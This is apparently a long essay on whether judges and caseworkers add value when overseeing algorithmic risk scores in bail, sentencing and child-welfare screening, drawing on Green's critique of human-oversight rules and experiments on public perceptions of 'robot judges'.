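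Money bail is a more serious complication. The study counts a defendant as detained if he stayed in jail because he did not pay, even if the judge expected him to pay and go home. If a judge sets the same bail for two men and only the riskier one can afford it, the safer man stays in jail. The judge then appears to have detained the wrong man, but never chose between them. The weaker judges set money bail about ten percentage points more often than the better ones, and their results were particularly poor when they did. Their decisions still had bad consequences, but better forecasts might not help in such cases. The remedy would be to use money bail less or ask what defendants can afford.

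The judges also had little information. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted under five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender said little of substance. The study doesn't show whether a judge who questions the defendant and hears real argument from both sides would find better reasons to depart or just collect more misleading impressions.

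### Why the results do not carry over to sentencing

The city's law allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so Angelova and colleagues could score judges by defendants' misconduct. They also checked whether judges were pursuing aims outside the law, such as leniency towards some kinds of defendants. They grouped defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and in every group at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the tool.

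They warn that the method does not suit sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several aims at once. For example, it would rate Virginia's judges lower for their leniency towards young offenders.

Researchers can still ask sentencing judges to predict whether defendants will reoffend, then check the predictions against what happens. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a 1999 study by Gottfredson, who used predictions that judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded for 960 defendants in 1977 and 1978. Twenty years later, the correlation between the predictions and actual reoffending was about 0.2, so the predictions explained only about 4 percent of the variation.

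That is poor, but it isn't clear that a tool would have done better. The model that Stevenson and Doleac built from Virginia's sentencing data explained less than 3 percent, though the two groups of offenders differ too much for a direct comparison. Where neither judge nor tool can predict much, departures are unlikely to affect public safety much, and there is more reason to judge a sentence by whether the offender deserved it.

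### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A departure can also correct for a miscalculated score. People may be better at correcting such errors than at out-predicting a correct score. A child welfare agency once tested this by accident.

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the staff who answer its child abuse hotline a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. Staff decide whether to send someone to investigate. For the highest-risk reports, the screen showed that an investigation was mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one. Because of a software fault, the tool sometimes read parts of a family's history as zero, so some scores shown to staff were too low and others too high.

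De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the staff did. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the rest. After investigators visited the families, the agency accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the others, so the staff had evidently noticed real differences between cases that the displayed scores missed.

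Staff were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all the reports that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake. They therefore went along with most of the false alarms but resisted some, even though resisting meant going to a supervisor. Below the top of the scale, they showed little sign of noticing inflated scores. That pattern would be worrying in a bail court, where an inflated score can keep someone in jail.

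De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the staff had unusually good conditions for catching errors. They could check the family's records for history that the tool had missed, they had time to look, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. The screen showed only the score. If it had also listed the facts behind the score, staff might have spotted the fault sooner, or they might have trusted the list and never opened the records.

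Judges have also caught such errors, as the New Jersey judge did with the wrongly counted pending charge in the Mercedes case. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that in Bushway and colleagues' study of miscalculated sentencing guidelines in Maryland, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offenses. Allegheny County showed the reverse pattern, so it is unclear which kind of error a bail judge would be more likely to miss. A judge who looks only at the page with the score, as Judge Brown said he did on busy days, has little chance of catching either kind.

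## What a human judge adds to accountability and public acceptance

A judge who predicts no better than a risk tool can still, unlike the tool, listen to the defendant, explain the decision, face reversal on appeal and, in many states, lose an election. These forms of accountability are a reason to keep a judge in charge even where overriding the tool makes predictions slightly worse, but only if they work in ordinary courtrooms.

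### Hearings, reasons, appeals and elections

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) recounts the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's view that adjudication differs from other ways of settling things because the people affected can present evidence and reasoned arguments. It also reviews psychological research in which people rated a procedure as fairer if they could speak, even when speaking had little effect on the result, as long as they felt that someone had listened and that their participation wasn't a sham.

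Many bail hearings would probably not meet that condition. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, defendants could speak, but the judge had usually already decided from the written report. Sentencing hearings come closer to Fuller's ideal because they are longer and both sides have usually read the presentence report.

When a judge gives reasons, the defendant knows what to dispute and a higher court has something to check. In the *Mercedes* case, a judge's reasons let New Jersey's supreme court find mistakes in both the pretrial report and the judge's thinking. But before the 2023 reform, judges in four Illinois counties often gave no reasons for bond decisions.

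Appeals courts mostly ask whether a judge abused the discretion the law gives trial judges, which is hard for a defendant to prove. Virginia's courts won't hear any complaint that a judge ignored the sentencing guidelines, and in *Loomis* the judge's assurance that the score had made no difference was enough to uphold the sentence. Appeals also take time, so someone in jail on a minor charge may be out before a higher court rules.

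Voters hold elected judges to account only for releasing defendants who turn out to be dangerous, because they rarely hear about a harmless defendant who stayed in jail. Fear of blame can also make judges harsher when they have learned nothing new about the defendants, which may be why some judges in the mid-Atlantic city released fewer people after an unrelated arrest.

All four forms of accountability apply to the judge's decision but barely to the earlier decisions about the tool. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that whether to predict something, which outcome to predict and how to measure accuracy are all value judgments. A defendant can appeal a detention order but usually cannot appeal a county's choice to recommend detention at a score of 4 instead of 6.

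### Ben Green's survey of oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the most thorough critique of relying on a human decision-maker. Green collected 41 documents that describe what people should do when a government uses an algorithm. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten, including the rulings in *Loomis* and *Malenchik*, concern either American criminal justice tools or the child welfare tool in Allegheny County. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment about an individual case, such as a judge's choice to follow or reject a recommendation.

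Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as European data protection law does. Green objects that these rules don't cover the most controversial cases, because courts and child welfare agencies already leave the final decision to a person. An agency that does automate a decision can avoid the rules by paying someone to approve the results. Many of these laws also let people request a human review afterwards, but that puts the burden on people already harmed by the decision, who may not know they have this right.

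Another fourteen documents, including all ten on the American tools, emphasize that officials are free to disagree with the algorithm. Green replies that people use this freedom badly. Studies of automation have found that operators overlook problems when no alarm sounds and follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. In experiments with predictive algorithms, people have rejected accurate predictions and accepted inaccurate ones. Green acknowledges that American judges regularly override risk tools, but says they typically do so to detain people the tool recommends releasing, and are often harsher with Black defendants than with white defendants who have the same score.

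The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" oversight. None defines the word precisely, but Green infers that the person must be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the other evidence. Judges can already override the algorithm, so the first condition adds nothing in court. Understanding an algorithm does not always help people oversee it. In some experiments, explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at catching its errors. Risk scores can also change how people weigh the other evidence. In simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw the scores gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without noticing.

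Green seems to accuse people of both following algorithms too much and departing from them too much. Someone who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones can do both. Suppose a tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of them right, and a reviewer reverses 20 at random. On average, 16 of those 20 were right and four were wrong, so the number of correct decisions falls from 80 to 68. This reviewer would look independent and would even satisfy some of the official guidance that Green examined, which treats decisions as effectively automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

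Green also thinks it is unreasonable to ask staff to check an algorithm's predictions. Governments adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. This is a strong argument against asking a judge to guess whether a risk score of 4 should be a 5. It is weaker when the judge has a fact that the tool lacks. A judge needs no statistical skill to notice that a defendant spent the past two years in custody and so had no chance to miss court.

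His evidence about automation bias also fits judges less well than some other officials. He cites London police officers who thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. But in field studies of risk tools, judges have usually changed few decisions after seeing a score. There is stronger evidence that judges make poor choices when they depart from the scores, and Angelova and colleagues later published results that add to it.

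### Who answers for a bad tool

Green's other main claim is that oversight rules do harm by making flawed tools acceptable. Lawmakers who would never let a dubious algorithm decide who is jailed may allow its use if a judge has the final say. If the judge can't correct the algorithm's faults, they remain and receive less public scrutiny. Green argues that if the court in *Loomis* wasn't comfortable with the accuracy of COMPAS, it should have kept the scores from judges until the tool improved, instead of attaching warnings and trusting judges to correct for its errors.

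The rules also shift blame from the people who chose the algorithm to the person who used it. Green's clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department had decided to use it anyway. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but answered critics by calling the result only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

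Green thinks even perfect reviewers would not solve this problem. If an algorithm is unjust for reasons other than inaccuracy, catching all its errors would only make it harder to argue against using it. For example, having a judge check a pretrial risk score does not address the objection that it is wrong to jail people for crimes they might commit.

But a judge is much more powerful than a Detroit detective, and Albright's results from Kentucky suggest that blame can also shift away from judges. If blame can shift both toward and away from the judge, nobody could end up responsible. Suppose that Daniel, the shoplifter with a score of 5, spends two months in jail because of a strict county's recommendation, and prosecutors then drop the case. The judge can point to the recommendation, the officials who wrote the county's table can reply that the judge was free to ignore it, and the tool's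 developers can say they only supplied a score.

### Testing the tool before judges use it

Green wants agencies to justify a tool in a written report that the public or an elected body must approve before anyone uses it. He doesn't want to ban all algorithms, or to remove the human and let the algorithm decide.

The report would first have to show that an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He would count an algorithm as trustworthy only if it had passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness and the public could inspect its code, data and development. COMPAS would presumably not qualify, because its weights are secret. The standards would be stricter for more serious decisions.

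| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

The agency would then have to show that people decide better with the algorithm. It would run laboratory experiments, first with laypeople, who are quicker and cheaper to recruit, and then with the officials who would use the tool. If these went well, the agency could adopt the tool but would have to keep monitoring it, for example by checking whether officials override it more often for one racial group. Green also suggests testing different arrangements, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice.

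As an example of public involvement, he points to an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there must report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss the report at a public meeting and get the city council's approval. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded to them.

Democratic approval alone would probably change less in criminal courts than Green hopes, because the legislatures of Virginia, Kentucky and New Jersey backed the use of risk tools in their states. Public comment doesn't guarantee a better tool either. After hostile public comments, Pennsylvania's sentencing commission hid the score from judges and gave them only a message, which they ignored.

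The demand for evidence would be a bigger change. Virginia's sentencing tool, which predicted poorly and didn't reduce incarceration, would have had trouble meeting it. The Public Safety Assessment might have had trouble too in Dane County, where Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in decisions. But researchers learned this by studying both tools in real cases, and laboratory experiments are a poor substitute. A court could make a randomized trial part of the approval process, as medical regulators do with drugs, though Dane County waited years for the final results of its trial.

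Testing only the algorithm also holds it to a standard that nobody has ever applied to unaided judges, and that some of New York's busiest judges would probably have failed. Green answers that rejecting an algorithm doesn't mean keeping the existing system. A state that wants fewer people in jail can restrict money bail, as Illinois did, without first finding out who is risky. That is a good answer for bail, but a judge deciding whether a particular thief is safe on probation will still make some kind of prediction.

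### Mercy, unusual facts and arguments

*Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, an article for lawyers in Advocate Magazine, argues that people want judges to have a conscience. It describes a judge who sees where the legal logic leads and responds, "I cannot do this. There must be another way." Most cases don't require a judge to do this, but the article argues that a case that does can look routine at first.

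Judges in Virginia showed leniency to many young offenders who would have been incarcerated if judges had followed the state's risk tool. A legislature could have achieved the same result by removing age from the formula, so this example doesn't show that leniency requires a judge. But a legislature can only write rules for situations it foresees, and some reasons for leniency are unique to one case.

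The racial gap in how New York judges follow recommendations for release suggests that judges don't show leniency evenly. People who defend discretion by citing its best uses tend to leave out that it also lets a judge refuse leniency for no good reason.

The case for a judge is stronger when something about the defendant or the charge makes the score misleading, and someone has to notice it. For example, a person charged with murder may get the lowest possible scores, or a record may look clean only because the defendant was in custody. Allegheny County's hotline staff caught many scores that were wrongly low, but they had time to look and access to the families' records. Green cites the Allegheny study but treats it as an exception. The study may be better evidence that catching errors depends on working conditions, since a judge with four minutes and a one-page report has neither the time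 nor the records that the hotline staff had.

A judge also gives the defendant somebody to persuade. Daniel's lawyer can check the nine answers behind his score, but only a judge can accept the argument that a pending shoplifting charge deserves fewer than three points. But Kleinberg and several coauthors, whom Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote, think that an algorithm makes the ingredients of a decision far more visible than a human judge does. A courtroom can combine these advantages if a published formula lets the defense correct the facts and see how many points each one adds, and a judge with time to listen decides whether it should add that many.

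Even skilled judges may not be able to supervise a risk-scoring tool. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, considers judges' skills, duties, motives and biases, and concludes that the oversight the EU's AI Act expects is too much for the presiding judge to do alone. A judge can spot a wrong answer in one defendant's report, but would need data on thousands of cases to discover that a tool overestimates the risk posed by everyone under 23.

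### What the public thinks of robot judges

Public acceptance is a separate argument for the human judge. People are more likely to obey the law and accept a court's decisions if they think the procedure is fair, so public distrust is a practical problem for a court even if its decisions are good. In a 2018 Pew survey, 42 percent of Americans considered automated risk scores acceptable for people up for parole and 56 percent did not, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025).

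Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether people object when no human makes the decision. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans one of three stories about a man who was denied a refund for a camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man got a hearing, and whether anyone could tell how much each factor had counted. They described both kinds of judge as highly competent. In March 2021 they repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

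| Change to the story | Effect on fairness, three stories (2020) | Effect on fairness, bail only (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision is easy to understand | +0.31 | +0.30 |

All these effects are statistically significant, but none is large. The penalty for the algorithm is about a third of a standard deviation, based on a rough calculation from the 2021 margin of error. The penalty was somewhat larger for sentencing than for the camera, but the difference could be due to chance.

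A hearing and an understandable decision together raised fairness ratings about as much as having a human judge did. Participants would therefore be expected to rate an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither. Hearings raised fairness ratings by similar amounts for algorithms and humans, even though John's hearing before the algorithm meant talking to a computer that transcribed his words.

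The researchers then estimated how much of the gap different beliefs explained. Participants' belief that the algorithm was less accurate explained 29 percent, and their belief that it was less thorough explained 27 percent. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective explained 12 percent, and doubts about whether he had a voice explained only 2 percent. These estimates rest on strong assumptions because the researchers couldn't assign beliefs at random. If the estimates are roughly right, people prefer human judges largely because they expect judges to do the job better, and evidence that an algorithm is more accurate might change their minds.

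### A judge who reviews the algorithm's advice

In practice, courts have judges consult algorithms, but no version of John's story included this arrangement. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, using two experiments with 7,651 participants, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The fairness gap disappeared when a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, even if the human barely scrutinized the recommendation.

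The Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) posted an abstract of an earlier version of the paper for a seminar. According to the abstract, the study had more than 4,800 observations and varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief. Even a brief review closed the whole gap.

Other studies mostly agree that people accept decisions that combine human and algorithmic judgment. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 264 participants rated AI judges as less fair than human ones but viewed hybrid decisions much like human decisions, though a sample of that size could easily miss a modest difference. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach studied decisions about policing, school admissions and refugees, not court decisions. Their participants considered purely algorithmic decisions the least fair, but also had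 doubts about purely human ones and preferred a combination with a lot of human involvement.

In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) showed 1,800 people stories about bail and sentencing judges. Participants generally saw judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than judges who used AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other experiments, because people may think that a judge who uses an algorithm follows a fair procedure and still respect that judge less. People may also rate an algorithm's help more favorably when they compare it with a decision made without a judge, but this can't explain much if each participant saw only one version.

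Race affects the answers, but not in one consistent way. In the study by Fine and colleagues, Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more than White and Hispanic participants did, and thought them fairer. In the ACLE abstract, the preference for human over robot courts was also weaker among Black participants. But Chen and colleagues found that adding a human reviewer closed the gap completely for White participants and for conservatives, and only partly for Black liberals. One possible reason is that a judge's presence reassures people only as much as they trust judges. Fine and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 84 percent of Black adults believed that the courts and law enforcement treat Black people less fairly than White people.

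Public acceptance also depends on what the algorithm does. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, asked 296 people in Lithuania how much automation would be fairest at different stages of a case. Respondents thought a moderate amount was fairest for gathering information, but wanted less for analyzing it and choosing a decision. Risk tools mostly work in the stages where respondents wanted less automation, since they analyze information and sometimes recommend a decision.

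### Whether the judge's presence is enough

The results on brief reviews suggest that public approval depends much more on whether a judge is present than on how much influence the judge has. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that a court could make a bad algorithm look legitimate by adding a judge who hardly looks at it. These experimental results support Green's claim that oversight gives false comfort, at least among people who read about a case.

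It is also puzzling. If people prefer human judges partly because they expect them to be thorough, telling them that the judge's review was brief should have brought back some of the gap. Perhaps participants assume that even a quick look by an experienced judge will catch anything outrageous. Or perhaps they first decide that human judges are fair and then describe them as thorough, in which case the earlier percentages don't explain much.

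Still, people gave lower ratings to human judges who refused a hearing or reached a decision that nobody could follow. *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found that sufficiently individualized reasons improved the perceived fairness of automated public decisions more than that of human ones, and closed most of the gap between them. The public seems to notice a hearing or an explanation more readily than the effort a judge puts into checking a recommendation, which outsiders can't see.

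The participants in these court experiments were judging what happened to somebody else, and no similar experiment has included people in jail. A defendant whose hearing lasts two minutes can tell whether the judge looked up from the report. If the judge didn't, the research on sham participation suggests that having a human in the room won't make up for it.
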